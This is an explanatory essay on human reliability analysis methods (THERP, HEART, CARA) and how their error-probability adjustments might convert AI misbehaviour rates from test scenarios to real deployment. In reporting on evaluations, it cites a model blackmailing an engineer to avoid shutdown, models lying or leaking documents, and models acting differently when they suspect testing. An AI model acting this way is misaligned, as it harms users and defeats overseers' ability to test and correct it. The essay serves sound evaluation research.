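# Human reliability analysis as a model for adjusting AI misbehaviour rates to context

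## Error probabilities for people and misbehaviour rates for AI

Human reliability analysis is a branch of safety engineering in which practitioners estimate how often people fail at the tasks a hazardous system depends on, and which conditions make failure more or less likely. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States did the first such analyses in the 1950s, when they studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. Many of the best-known methods come from work on nuclear power from the 1970s onwards.

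AI developers have what looks like a similar problem. They place a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a test scenario and count how often it lies to a user, leaks a document or ignores an instruction. The count holds for that scenario, but a developer deciding whether to release the model wants to know how often the same thing will happen in ordinary use, where conditions differ from the test in many ways at once. Human reliability analysts have spent decades adjusting error rates for differences in conditions, so their methods are worth examining to see how much of them would work for AI.

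### Why a reactor model needs a number for the operator

A probabilistic risk assessment models the ways a plant could come to harm, with a probability for each step. Analysts start from an initiating event, such as a loss of grid power, and draw a tree of what could follow. At each fork, a safety system works or fails, or an operator acts or does not. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes a sample tree in which "operator restores flow" is a fork alongside those for emergency pumps and firewater. Four of the tree's 14 paths end in fuel damage.

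The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event times the probability of each branch on the path. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the initiating event happens once in 100 years, that the automatic backup then fails one time in 100, and that the operator, who could still start a pump by hand, fails to do so with probability 0.025. Fuel damage by this path then has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.025 per year, or 2.5 times in a million years. An analyst who leaves the operator out is assuming either that the operator never fails, which removes the path, or that the operator always fails, which raises the frequency to 100 times in a million years. Neither assumption is believable, so someone has to estimate the probability that the operator fails.

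Kelly and Boring show how an analyst might arrive at 0.025. Their example is a crew that has to isolate the reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. The crew fails if it does not restore signal power (0.01), or does not restore power to the control circuits (0.01), or does not close either of two valves. For the valves the course gives 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and both must go wrong, so the analyst multiplies: 0.005. Any one of the three failures is enough, so the analyst adds: 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.025. (Adding slightly overstates the total. If the three are independent the exact figure is 0.0248, and with numbers this small nobody minds.)

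The second figure in the product, 0.5, has to be the chance of missing valve 2 *given that* the crew has already missed valve 1. An analyst who treated the two misses as independent, at 0.01 each, would get 0.0001 for the pair, which is fifty times lower. The change in the chance of a second failure once a first has occurred is called dependence.

These estimates have practical consequences. A 1985 NRC case study, which Kelly and Boring cite, attributed 50 to 70% of the risk at nuclear plants to human error. The opening remarks at an NRC meeting on human reliability analysis linked the subject to the growing influence of risk assessment in regulation, and called for a full understanding of the uncertainties (NRC, 2014). NRC staff use such assessments when they review requests to change a plant's licence, according to *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment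 (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), which presents one of the agency's newer methods.

### The forgotten attachment

One exercise in Kelly and Boring's course is to estimate the chance of forgetting the attachment on an email to one's manager. Suppose an office worker sends 1,000 emails that need an attachment and forgets it on five of them. The *human error probability*, meaning the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one opportunity, is 0.005. Emails that need no attachment are not opportunities for this error, so including them would make the worker look more reliable than they are.

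If the thousand emails come from ordinary working days, 0.005 is also the *nominal error probability*, which is the human error probability under ordinary conditions, before any adjustment. Kelly and Boring put the error probability for average performance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so the invented figure is plausible.

A *performance shaping factor* is a condition of the person, task or surroundings that makes error more or less likely. Some are internal, such as skill or stress, and others external, such as noise or badly placed controls. For the email, hurry would be one factor. A mail program that warns the sender when the text mentions an attachment and there is none would be another. A *multiplier* is the number by which a factor scales the nominal error probability. If hurry has a multiplier of 4 and the warning a multiplier of 0.1, the estimate for a hurried worker with the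 warning switched on is

0.005 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.002.

Analysts who use SPAR-H, one of the NRC's methods, work in essentially this way with eight factors.

The method needs only one nominal figure and two multipliers, perhaps from quite different studies, so nobody has to watch hurried workers using that mail program. But it assumes that hurry multiplies the error probability by the same factor with the warning as without it. If the warning catches nearly all the slips that hurry causes, the product is too high. This is an *interaction*, a case in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

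### Propensity and scenario rate

For AI models, the term corresponding to a liability to error is *propensity*, which means a model's tendency to act in a given way when it is able to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as "the tendencies of models to exhibit particular behaviours", and *PropensityBench* (2025) distinguishes what models can do from what they would do. For example, a model that could write a convincing threat but never does has the ability to make threats but a low propensity to do so.

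AI misbehaviour can be compared with human error because human reliability analysts use "human error" to cover more than slips by people who meant to do the right thing. One of the definitions in Kelly and Boring's course includes intentional circumvention. The course also teaches the psychologist James Reason's classification, which includes violations, meaning wilful rule-breaking that need not be malicious. Deliberate misconduct is therefore within the subject's scope, even if the errors with valves and attachments are mostly lapses.

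A *scenario rate* is the share of runs of one test scenario in which a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, for example, gives a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 in a fictional situation where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and zero for the company's models since Claude Haiku 4.5.

The 96% comes from a scenario written to bring misbehaviour out, so it does not estimate how often Opus 4 blackmails its users. In *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the researchers typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their scenarios and had to change them until some appeared. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, a tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen even once, and could learn almost nothing about causes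 from one case. Testers therefore make the situation more provocative, which takes far fewer runs.

The drawback is that the rate then depends on how hard the testers searched and what they searched with. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) caution that they were deliberately looking for interesting failures and that their scenarios often include details tailored to the models they were working with at the time. A low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario in which it would misbehave. They also ran each scenario 20 times per model, which is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to estimate its rate precisely. By the confidence interval they use, zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

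UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a plain-language account of the institute's study, concedes the critics' point that when researchers find a behaviour by looking for it, its prevalence "in the wild" remains unclear. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about tests in general, calling test prompts "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". *Evaluation awareness*, a model's belief or suspicion that it is being tested, is a further difficulty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that does so may behave differently in the two.

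Provocative scenarios are useful for showing that a safeguard can fail, since one failure is enough to show this, however contrived the circumstances. They become a problem when someone uses them to estimate how often failures occur.

### From the scenario to use, in two steps

The first step converts a scenario rate into a *context-specific rate*, the estimated rate of misbehaviour in a stated context of use, such as a coding agent with access to a company's servers, working overnight without supervision. The estimate has to allow for each known difference between the scenario and the context. For example, the scenario might include a threat to the model that is absent from the context.

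The second step goes from many context-specific rates to one *unconditional rate*, their average weighted by how often each context occurs:

unconditional rate = sum over contexts of (share of use) × (rate in that context).

Here is an invented case with three contexts.

| Context | Share of use | Rate in that context | Contribution per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions and drafting | 98.9% | 0.001% | 1.0 |
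| Agent work with broad permissions | 1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Agent work in which the model's instructions conflict with its user's wishes | 0.1% | 5% | 5.0 |

The unconditional rate is about 7 in 100,000. More than two thirds of it comes from a context that makes up a thousandth of use, so misjudging that share of use by a factor of two would distort the estimate more than misjudging the rate for ordinary questions by the same factor. Good context-specific rates are of limited help without knowledge of how people use the model.

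Risk assessors do the same calculation in an event tree. They multiply how often a situation arises by the chance of failure in it, then add up the paths that end badly. An analyst of human error starts with a rate for ordinary conditions and usually adjusts it upwards for stress or haste, but someone who starts with a scenario rate has a figure from extraordinary conditions and must adjust it down, often by a very large amount.

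### Multiplying probabilities and multiplying odds

Multiplying a probability to adjust it for context can give an impossible result above 1. For example, multiplying a probability of 0.5 by 4 gives 2. The alternative is to multiply the odds. If an event has probability *p*, its *odds* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. An *odds ratio* is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds.

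Doubling odds of 1 to 99 gives 2 to 99, a probability of 2/101, or 1.98%. Doubling odds of 1 to 1 gives 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

| Starting probability | Probability doubled | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.98% |
| 10% | 20% | 18.2% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 80% | impossible | 88.9% |

In general, a factor with odds ratio *k* turns a probability *p* into

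*kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*).

When (*k* − 1)*p* is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the result is close to *kp*, which is what a multiplier would give. The two can differ even when *p* is small, if *k* is large. For example, starting from 1%, an odds ratio of 50 gives 34%, while a multiplier of 50 gives 50%.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds because going from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than going from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. Going from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds in each case. UK AISI tells general readers that an odds ratio of 1.5 roughly means 1.5 times the rate. This is a fair approximation for rare behaviour, but at a scenario rate of 50% the same odds ratio gives 60%, only 1.2 times the rate.

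Analysts of human error can often ignore the distinction between dividing a probability and dividing the odds, since their nominal error probabilities are around 1 in 100 or lower. For AI scenarios, where rates can be much higher, the choice can change the estimate substantially. Suppose the rate in a scenario is 96%, and the context of interest lacks several provocations that together account for a factor of 100. Dividing the probability by 100 gives just under 1%. Dividing the odds by 100 takes them from 24 to 1 down to 0.24 to 1, which is a probability of 19%, about twenty times the first estimate. A scenario rate of zero stays at zero on either scale, whatever the factor, but 20 runs without misbehaviour don't show that the model will never misbehave.

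Working in odds at least keeps every estimated probability between 0 and 1. Only data can show whether a factor has the same odds ratio at a rate of 96% as at a rate of 1%.

### Can the factors travel?

Suppose a developer knows the odds ratio for each factor that differs between a scenario and a context of use. Removing the effects of these factors from the scenario rate leaves the *scenario baseline*, the part of the rate specific to that scenario and model. When Järviniemi and colleagues pool their data, they fit a separate baseline for each pairing of model and scenario but assume that each factor has the same effect across all pairings. Anyone who applies an odds ratio to a new context relies on this assumption, and still has to find a baseline for a context in which nobody has run a test.

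The researchers doubt that their results will transfer to real use. They had optimised the scenarios to produce misbehaviour, which could lead a model to role-play, and some models' outputs showed signs of suspicion that the scenario was a test. Much of the misbehaviour was also fairly mild, so the same factors might have different effects on more serious misbehaviour. An analyst who takes a multiplier for time pressure from one control room and applies it in another is also assuming that the effect will transfer, although people at least resemble one another. Analysts in both fields need to establish whether a factor measured in one setting keeps enough of its effect in another to be useful there.

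## THERP and the control-room task

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is the oldest formal method of human reliability analysis. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, calls it the best known and most widely used, and traces most of the field's vocabulary to it. An analyst using THERP breaks a task into small steps, looks up an error probability for each step in a table, adjusts these probabilities for the conditions, and adds up the probabilities of the different ways the whole task could fail.

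### From weapons assembly to reactors

Alan Swain, a human factors engineer at Sandia, presented an early version of the method at a symposium in 1962. Swain's *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* followed in 1963. For the rest of the decade Swain and his colleagues collected figures for the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. In 1969 Swain and Jens Rasmussen, of the Risø laboratory in Denmark, discussed whether the method would work for nuclear power.

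By 1975 Swain had worked out how to apply THERP to reactors, as part of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), a US government assessment of accident risks. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) cites one of the study's estimates, a probability of 0.001 for activating a switch in error. The estimate assumes that the operator has correctly decided what to do, so it covers only slips of the hand.

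Swain and a Sandia colleague, Henry Guttmann, then spent years turning the study's analyses into a general reference work. Swain's *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1978) describes two years of work on it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 made the subject more urgent. The NRC circulated a draft for comment in October 1980, and the final version came out in 1983 as Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

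### Breaking the task into steps

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), the handbook's companion volume, begins with a visit to the plant. The analyst then talks or walks through the task with an operator, asking questions until able to perform it or at least follow it fully. The analyst notes any time limits, who does what, which cues prompt each action, and what might alert the crew to a mistake.

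For each step, the analyst lists the likely errors of omission (leaving the step out) and commission (doing it wrongly). Most are failures to follow a directive, such as a written procedure, an oral instruction or standard shop practice. The analyst rarely lists actions that nobody called for. An analyst may notice that a panel's layout makes it easy to pick the wrong switch, but will not usually predict which one the operator would pick or what it would do to the plant.

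Bell and Swain leave out sabotage. They assume that all staff act in what they believe to be the plant's best interests, so employees who depart from a procedure on purpose do so because their own way seems safer, cheaper or more efficient, or because the procedure seems unnecessary. The engineering standard that Boring and Gertman (2016) quote in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, a later edition of the NRC's course, also excludes malevolent behaviour from its definition of human error.

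THERP covers only some of the AI behaviour that developers worry about. A coding agent that skips a required test because the test looks pointless is much like an employee who takes a shortcut, and an analyst going through the procedure would list that error. But an analyst who broke "summarise the engineer's emails" into steps would not list blackmail as a possible error.

The analyst next draws the listed errors as forks in an event tree, in the order they could occur. This tree describes a single human task, and its result goes into the larger tree for the plant.

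### Looking up the nominal figures

The handbook's tables give a nominal error probability for each kind of step. SPAR-H borrowed many of its values from THERP, and Boring and Blackman traced several of the entries to document where those values came from. The table below shows some of the entries they traced.

| Error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Following a step of a short written procedure incorrectly | 0.001 |
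| The same, in a long procedure (more than ten steps) | 0.003 |
| Misreading a meter or digital display when checking it | 0.001 |
| Choosing the wrong hand-operated valve, where the right one has a clear label and stands apart | 0.001 |
| Control-room crew fails to diagnose an abnormal event within one minute | 1 |
| The same, within 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| The same, within one hour | 0.001 |

The last three rows are points on a curve from one of the handbook's models of diagnosis, in which the chance of failure depends only on how much time the crew has. In this model, a crew is certain to fail with one minute, has a 1% chance of failing with half an hour, and has a 0.1% chance with an hour, however clear or confusing its instruments are.

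All the figures assume the ordinary conditions that Bell and Swain list. The plant is running normally, and the operators' stress is at the level where people perform best. The operators are properly licensed and qualified, have spent at least six months in the job, and do not need protective clothing. Lighting, noise and comfort in the control room are adequate, and management controls are about average for the industry. Bell and Swain concede that judging whether a given plant is close enough to this description is highly subjective, and that there are no absolute guidelines for doing so.

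The analyst also has to decide which table entry fits the step. Bell and Swain's test is whether the step and the task in the table demand similar behaviour from the operator, even if the equipment is different. Boring and Gertman show how this can go wrong, using a pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's concerto K. 453, which has 3,996 critical keystrokes. THERP's range for routine, repetitive operations is 0.003 to 0.01 per operation, which would mean between 12 and 40 wrong notes in every performance, too many for a concert pianist to keep a career. Although pressing a key may look like a routine operation, the table entry doesn't account for how much a professional has practised these particular notes.

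An AI developer starting from a published misbehaviour rate would have the same difficulty. Two scenarios may both involve "an agent with access to email" but differ greatly in what could lead the model to misbehave.

### Adjusting for stress and skill

The analyst then multiplies the nominal error probability to allow for stress, the type of task and the worker's experience. The available multipliers are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10. Boring and Blackman report that the multiplier reaches 5 for skilled workers and 10 for novices at the higher levels of stress. A nominal probability of 0.001 therefore rises to 0.005 for a skilled worker under severe stress, and to 0.01 for a novice.

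Swain and Guttmann's table gives a multiplier for each combination of stress and skill, because the two factors interact. The skilled worker and the novice get the same multiplier at low stress, and their multipliers diverge only as stress rises. Listing every combination is the simplest way to handle an interaction, and it is easy with two factors, but twelve factors, each either present or absent, would require 4,096 values. An analyst with a long list of factors therefore has to assume that most of them act independently.

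THERP gives less guidance for other conditions. Bell and Swain advise raising the estimate towards the top of its uncertainty range if a plant's labels are very poor, and perhaps lowering it if the plant's system for tagging equipment is particularly good. They give no formula for the size of either adjustment. *Diamond Anniversary of THERP* (Julius, 2022), from a panel on the method's sixtieth anniversary, lists among the "allegations" against THERP that stress is its only performance shaping factor. That is an exaggeration, but the definite numbers THERP offers are for stress and skill.

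### When one error makes another more likely

Plants often have a second person check the first one's work. Suppose an operator fails at a step with probability 0.003, and a checker working alone would fail with the same probability. If the two failures are independent, both happen 9 times in a million (0.003 × 0.003). But the checker may trust the operator or be reading the same misleading label, so the analyst has to allow for dependence.

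THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Boring and Gertman set out the formulas, in which *N* is the probability that the second person would fail if there were no dependence.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person fails, given that the first has | With *N* = 0.003 | Both fail, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.003 | 9 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.053 | 159 |
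| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.145 | 436 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.5015 | 1,505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |

High dependence makes joint failure 167 times as likely, raising its probability from 9 in a million to about 1.5 in a thousand. With complete dependence, the checker catches none of the errors.

Each formula raises the probability from *N* by a fixed fraction of the distance to 1: a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. When *N* is small, its exact value therefore hardly affects the result. Replacing the checker with one who is ten times as careful (*N* = 0.0003) lowers the high-dependence figure only from 0.5015 to 0.50015. The plant would gain far more by making the check more independent, for example by having the checker work from a separate instrument. For *N* = 0.01, the high-dependence formula gives 0.505, which rounds to the 0.5 that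 Kelly and Boring used for missing a second valve after missing the first.

The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging the situation. Boring and Gertman call dependence direct when the outcome of one step affects the next, as when a first failure makes the operator so anxious that a second becomes more likely. They call it indirect when a condition changes how the steps relate to each other. For example, stress may lead operators to defer to the shift supervisor on every decision, so that the supervisor's mistake affects every decision. Stress that only makes every error more likely does not count as dependence.

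A first error can also make a second less likely, for instance by setting off an alarm that makes the operator more careful. The five levels do not cover this, and Bell and Swain tell analysts to find some other basis for the estimate.

THERP applied its dependence levels only to steps within one task. Later analysts extended the idea to different failures in the same accident, and Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, observes that most methods in practice still rely on THERP's notion that "error begets error". THERP's treatment of dependence looks easier to apply to AI than its tables do. If a developer uses one copy of a model to review the work of another, the two are likely to share blind spots, and multiplying their separate failure rates would make the review look much more reliable than it is.

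### Recovery, and adding up the branches

In THERP, a recovery factor is anything, such as a checker or an alarm, that prevents an error from having unwanted effects or gives someone the chance to notice it in time. The analyst multiplies the probability of the error by the probability that recovery fails, which gives the probability of an *unrecovered* error.

Bell and Swain usually leave this step until they have worked out a first total, because the analyst doesn't need to study recovery from an error that is too rare to matter even when nobody corrects it. ASEP, a simplified version of THERP that Swain produced in 1987, saves more work by setting the chance that recovery fails at a fixed 0.1. For the operator above, that gives 300 unrecovered errors per million, which falls between the results for low and moderate dependence.

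In an invented example, alarms sound and a crew has 30 minutes to work out that a pipe is leaking. The diagnosis curve gives a 0.01 chance that they fail. An operator must then close a valve, one step in a long written procedure, and a colleague checks that step. Each starts with a 0.003 chance of error. Both are skilled but under severe stress, so each figure rises fivefold to 0.015. The analyst judges the dependence between them to be high, which makes the colleague's chance of missing the operator's error (1 + 0.015)/2 = 0.5075.

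The task can fail in two ways. The crew may fail to diagnose the leak, with probability 0.01. Or it may diagnose the leak (0.99), after which the operator gets the step wrong (0.015) and the colleague misses the error (0.5075). The total is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.015 × 0.5075 = 0.0175.

Because so many of the inputs are judgements, Bell and Swain recommend a sensitivity analysis where the result warrants it. The analyst varies one assumption at a time and sees how much the total changes. The results below are for two levels of dependence and two amounts of time.

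| | 30 minutes for diagnosis | One hour for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High dependence | 0.0175 | 0.0086 |
| Zero dependence | 0.0102 | 0.0012 |

With 30 minutes, the choice between zero and high dependence changes the total by a factor of less than two, because most failures are failures of diagnosis. With an hour, the same choice changes it by a factor of seven. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on the diagnosis in the 30-minute case and on the checker in the one-hour case.

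### Where the figures came from

Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the handbook's figures are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that demand similar behaviour. Boring and Gertman name weapons manufacturing and chemical processing as sources, alongside reactor control rooms and expert estimates. The chapter on sources in the 1980 draft of Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* also lists training simulators, military data, field studies and laboratory experiments with artificial tasks.

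Each nominal figure has an uncertainty range, which Bell and Swain intend to cover roughly the 5th to the 95th percentile of the error probabilities that analysts would meet across all situations. A figure of 0.003, for example, might have a range of 0.001 to 0.009. These ranges also rest on judgement, and Bell and Swain warn against reading them as statistical confidence limits. Expert judgement is therefore needed to extrapolate the table value, set its range, match it to a task and pick a level of dependence. Bell and Swain do not say what share of the table values rests on judgement alone, but they tell analysts to use better data wherever they can find it.

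Swain regretted that the data never improved much. In a 2008 exchange that Boring quotes, he called the lack of research to produce harder figures "a disappointment to me" and insisted that the tables were "not written in stone". Julius Persensky, who led human factors research at the NRC, told Boring and others that part of the reason was that errors in this field are so rare that an experimenter would need many more participants, or much longer sessions, to see them. An AI developer can run a model through the same scenario thousands of times at modest cost, so an AI version of THERP need not rely as heavily on borrowed figures.

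A more serious weakness for this purpose is that most entries in the tables concern actions that follow a rule. Bell and Swain admit that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision. At Three Mile Island the operators cut off water that the reactor needed because they misunderstood its condition, and a table of slips with switches would have been little help in estimating the chance of that misunderstanding. Swain and Guttmann tried to fill the gap with the diagnosis curve, but it relies on time, which is a crude stand-in for everything that goes into a judgement. When an AI model deceives a user or ignores an instruction, the failure is usually in what it decides to do, and THERP is least useful for failures of that kind.

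Swain and Guttmann also made modest claims about how their numbers could be used. The draft's abstract recommends them for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". If every figure is too high by a factor of three, the figures can still show correctly which of two control panels is safer. But such figures would not give a developer the actual rate of misbehaviour to expect after release. Tests against real crews are needed to establish whether THERP's absolute figures are accurate.

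## HEART and its version for air traffic control

Jeremy Williams, then at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, outlined the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) at a conference in 1985. He replaced THERP's long tables with nine generic tasks and a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. HEART was quick to use and not specific to nuclear power, and analysts have since applied it to railways, hospitals, offshore platforms and aviation.

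### From a generic task to an error probability

The analyst first picks the generic task that best matches the real one. A review of design methods by HFIDTC (2003), a British defence research centre for human factors, reproduces the list of generic tasks. The highest nominal error probability, 0.55, is for a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed with no real idea of the consequences. The lowest, 0.00002, is for responding correctly to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system. Task F is restoring a system or shifting it to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. Its nominal error probability is 0.003, according to *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), a survey for Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

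THERP's nominal figures are for ordinary working conditions, but HEART's are for "perfect" ones, so every adjustment in HEART raises the estimate. Williams called the performance shaping factors on the list *error-producing conditions*. Each has a maximum effect, which is the multiplier for going from good conditions to bad. The table shows some of them.

| Error-producing condition | Maximum effect |
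|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with a situation that is important but rare or new | 17 |
| Shortage of time to detect and correct errors | 11 |
| Need to unlearn a technique and apply an opposite one | 6 |
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | 4 |
| Inexperience | 3 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 |
| Conflict between immediate and long-term objectives | 2.5 |
| Incentive to use other, more dangerous procedures | 2 |
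| Low morale | 1.2 |

Conditions are seldom at their worst, so the analyst judges what share of the maximum effect is present, from 0 to 1. The multiplier for the condition is then

(maximum effect − 1) × share + 1.

A share of 0 gives a multiplier of 1, and a share of 1 gives the maximum effect. The analyst multiplies the nominal error probability by the multipliers for all the conditions present. If the product exceeds 1, the analyst records 1.

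Suppose an operator has to switch a plant to its backup pumps by following a written procedure, which is task F. The analyst judges the shortage of time at a share of 0.4 and the operator's inexperience at 0.5:

- shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- inexperience: (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2
- error probability: 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03.

A second analyst who put the time shortage at 0.8 would get a multiplier of 9 and a result of 0.054. A share of 0.1 would give 0.012, and a share of 1 would give 0.066, so this one judgement can change the result more than fivefold. It is not clear what conditions in a control room would count as four tenths of a time shortage. HFIDTC reports a complaint by Barry Kirwan, a British specialist in these methods, that there is little published guidance on judging the shares and that analysts differ considerably in how they do it.

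The choice of generic task can matter even more. Task B is shifting or restoring a system on a single attempt without supervision or procedures, and its nominal error probability is 0.26, which is 87 times that of task F. If a plant's written procedure is nearly useless and nobody checks the work, one analyst could call the job task F and add the conditions for poor procedures and missing checks, each with a maximum effect of 3, for a result of 0.027. Another could reasonably call it task B and get 0.26. Someone adjusting an AI misbehaviour rate would have a similar choice between treating a lack of oversight as a factor to adjust for and as a different scenario with its own baseline.

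Bell and Holroyd also warn of double counting, because the task descriptions already imply some of the conditions. The 0.55 for an unfamiliar task performed at speed already accounts for both conditions, so an analyst should not also multiply it by 17 for unfamiliarity and 11 for haste. HEART also doesn't account for interactions between conditions, or for dependence between one error and the next.

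HEART is more reliable when an analyst uses it to decide what to fix. HFIDTC gives a worked example from Kirwan in which five conditions raise the error probability for task F from 0.003 to 0.27. The largest contribution, a factor of 6, comes from operators having to unlearn an old technique. Redesigning the task so that the old technique still works would cut the estimate to 0.045. Raising morale instead would barely lower it, since low morale contributes a factor of only 1.12. HEART suggests remedies for each condition, so the same calculation shows where a remedy would help most. As with THERP, the ranking of conditions holds even if the nominal figure is wrong.

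### Thirty years of evidence for the multipliers

Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against three decades of research. They went through about 25,000 papers and kept the 180 that reported usable error data from at least ten people per experimental condition, with participants who resembled the working population. For each multiplier, they looked at how the results clustered and estimated a worst case, using their own judgement to deal with outliers.

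They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions and multipliers were fit for purpose. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because they kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it. For example, they kept the conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, although they say that nobody has studied it systematically. This is one of the conditions an AI developer would most like to know about. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his consultancy paid for part of the work.

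Bell and Williams revised six multipliers, all of them small, and raised each one. The multiplier for inconsistent displays and procedures went from 1.2 to 3. The multiplier for each additional, unneeded team member went from 1.03 to 1.2, and the only new evidence for this was a study in which people failed a driving test 1.29 times as often when another person was present. Bell and Williams also added two conditions, distraction (with a maximum effect of 4) and time of day (2.4). They say they were somewhat surprised that the figure for distraction was so low, since intuition suggests that a major disruption would multiply errors by far more.

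The multiplier for high emotional stress went from 1.3 to 2. THERP's multipliers for severe stress are 5 and 10, so the two methods differ severalfold on one of the most familiar factors in the field. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since HEART lists shortage of time separately. Part may come from the experiments, in which the stress was presumably milder than in a reactor accident. Bell and Williams suspect that the true figure is higher than 2 but say that the research does not show by how much. They think the effects of HEART's conditions are established, as is which effects are larger, but that their sizes are still an open question.

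### CARA: new tasks, borrowed multipliers

European air traffic authorities have to show that their systems meet a numerical safety target, and much of the risk depends on controllers. Kirwan and Gibson (2007), in *CARA*, set out the basis for a method specific to air traffic control, Controller Action Reliability Assessment. They argued that air traffic control could not simply adopt another industry's method, because controlling aircraft is very different from running a reactor and error data from elsewhere might not be relevant. Air traffic control had almost no error probabilities of its own. Incident reports showed what kinds of mistake controllers make but not how often, particularly because controllers and pilots are so good at catching errors before they do harm.

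Gibson and Kirwan describe the finished scheme in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*. They kept HEART's formula and replaced its generic tasks with 13 new ones, most of them parts of a controller's job. For the nominal figures, they searched an existing database of human errors and the research literature on air traffic control, collected data from simulations, and asked experts where they had to. Where several studies covered a task, they took the geometric mean, which suits figures that differ by powers of ten. The geometric mean of 0.001 and 0.1 is 0.01, while the ordinary average is about 0.05. The table shows seven of the tasks. A "conflict" means that two aircraft are on course to come too close together.

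| Task | Nominal error probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a unique and trusted signal that is both audible and visible | 0.0004 | none |
| Issue an instruction without a slip of the tongue | 0.002 | 0.001–0.003 |
| Search the radar display, with some confusable information on it | 0.005 | 0.002–0.02 |
| Identify a routine conflict | 0.01 | none (holding value) |
| Respond to a visual change in a display | 0.13 | 0.05–0.3 |
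| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09–0.39 |
| Notice an unanticipated change on the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 |

Gibson and Kirwan label four of the 13 figures "holding values", to be used until better data are available. These four cover identifying routine conflicts, solving moderately complex ones, planning aircraft in and out of a sector, and managing routine traffic, so the method has the least data on controllers' everyday work.

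The new tasks reduce some of HEART's problems. The entry for complex conflicts under time pressure includes an instruction not to apply the time pressure condition as well, which prevents double counting. The tasks are also closer to the real work, so the analyst needs fewer conditions and makes fewer judgements about what share of each condition's effect to apply.

Gibson and Kirwan also drew up a new list of 22 conditions for CARA, some specific to the job, such as traffic complexity and poor handovers between shifts (both with a maximum effect of 10). Although they had doubted that other industries' data would apply, they took the multipliers largely from methods built for those industries, including HEART and some from nuclear power, as an adequate short-term solution. Time pressure kept its HEART multiplier of 11. The need to unlearn a technique went from 6 to 24, and high emotional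 stress, now combined with ill health, went to 5. Four conditions, including weather and trust in the system, have no multiplier.

This is a reasonable way to divide scarce research effort if the effect of haste varies less between workplaces than the basic error rate does. Järviniemi and colleagues made a similar assumption when they pooled their AI data. Gibson and Kirwan did not test this assumption, but they said they intended to check the multipliers later against incident data, and perhaps to derive them from experiments.

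Borrowed multipliers can also give impossible probabilities when the nominal figure is high. The nominal failure probability for noticing an unanticipated change on the radar is 0.3. If traffic complexity is present at a share of 0.3, its multiplier is (10 − 1) × 0.3 + 1 = 3.7. The product is 1.11, so the analyst would have to record certain failure. Multiplying the odds by 3.7 instead gives a probability of 61%. Many AI scenario rates are 0.3 or higher, so a developer who copied HEART's formula would often reach the cap of 1.

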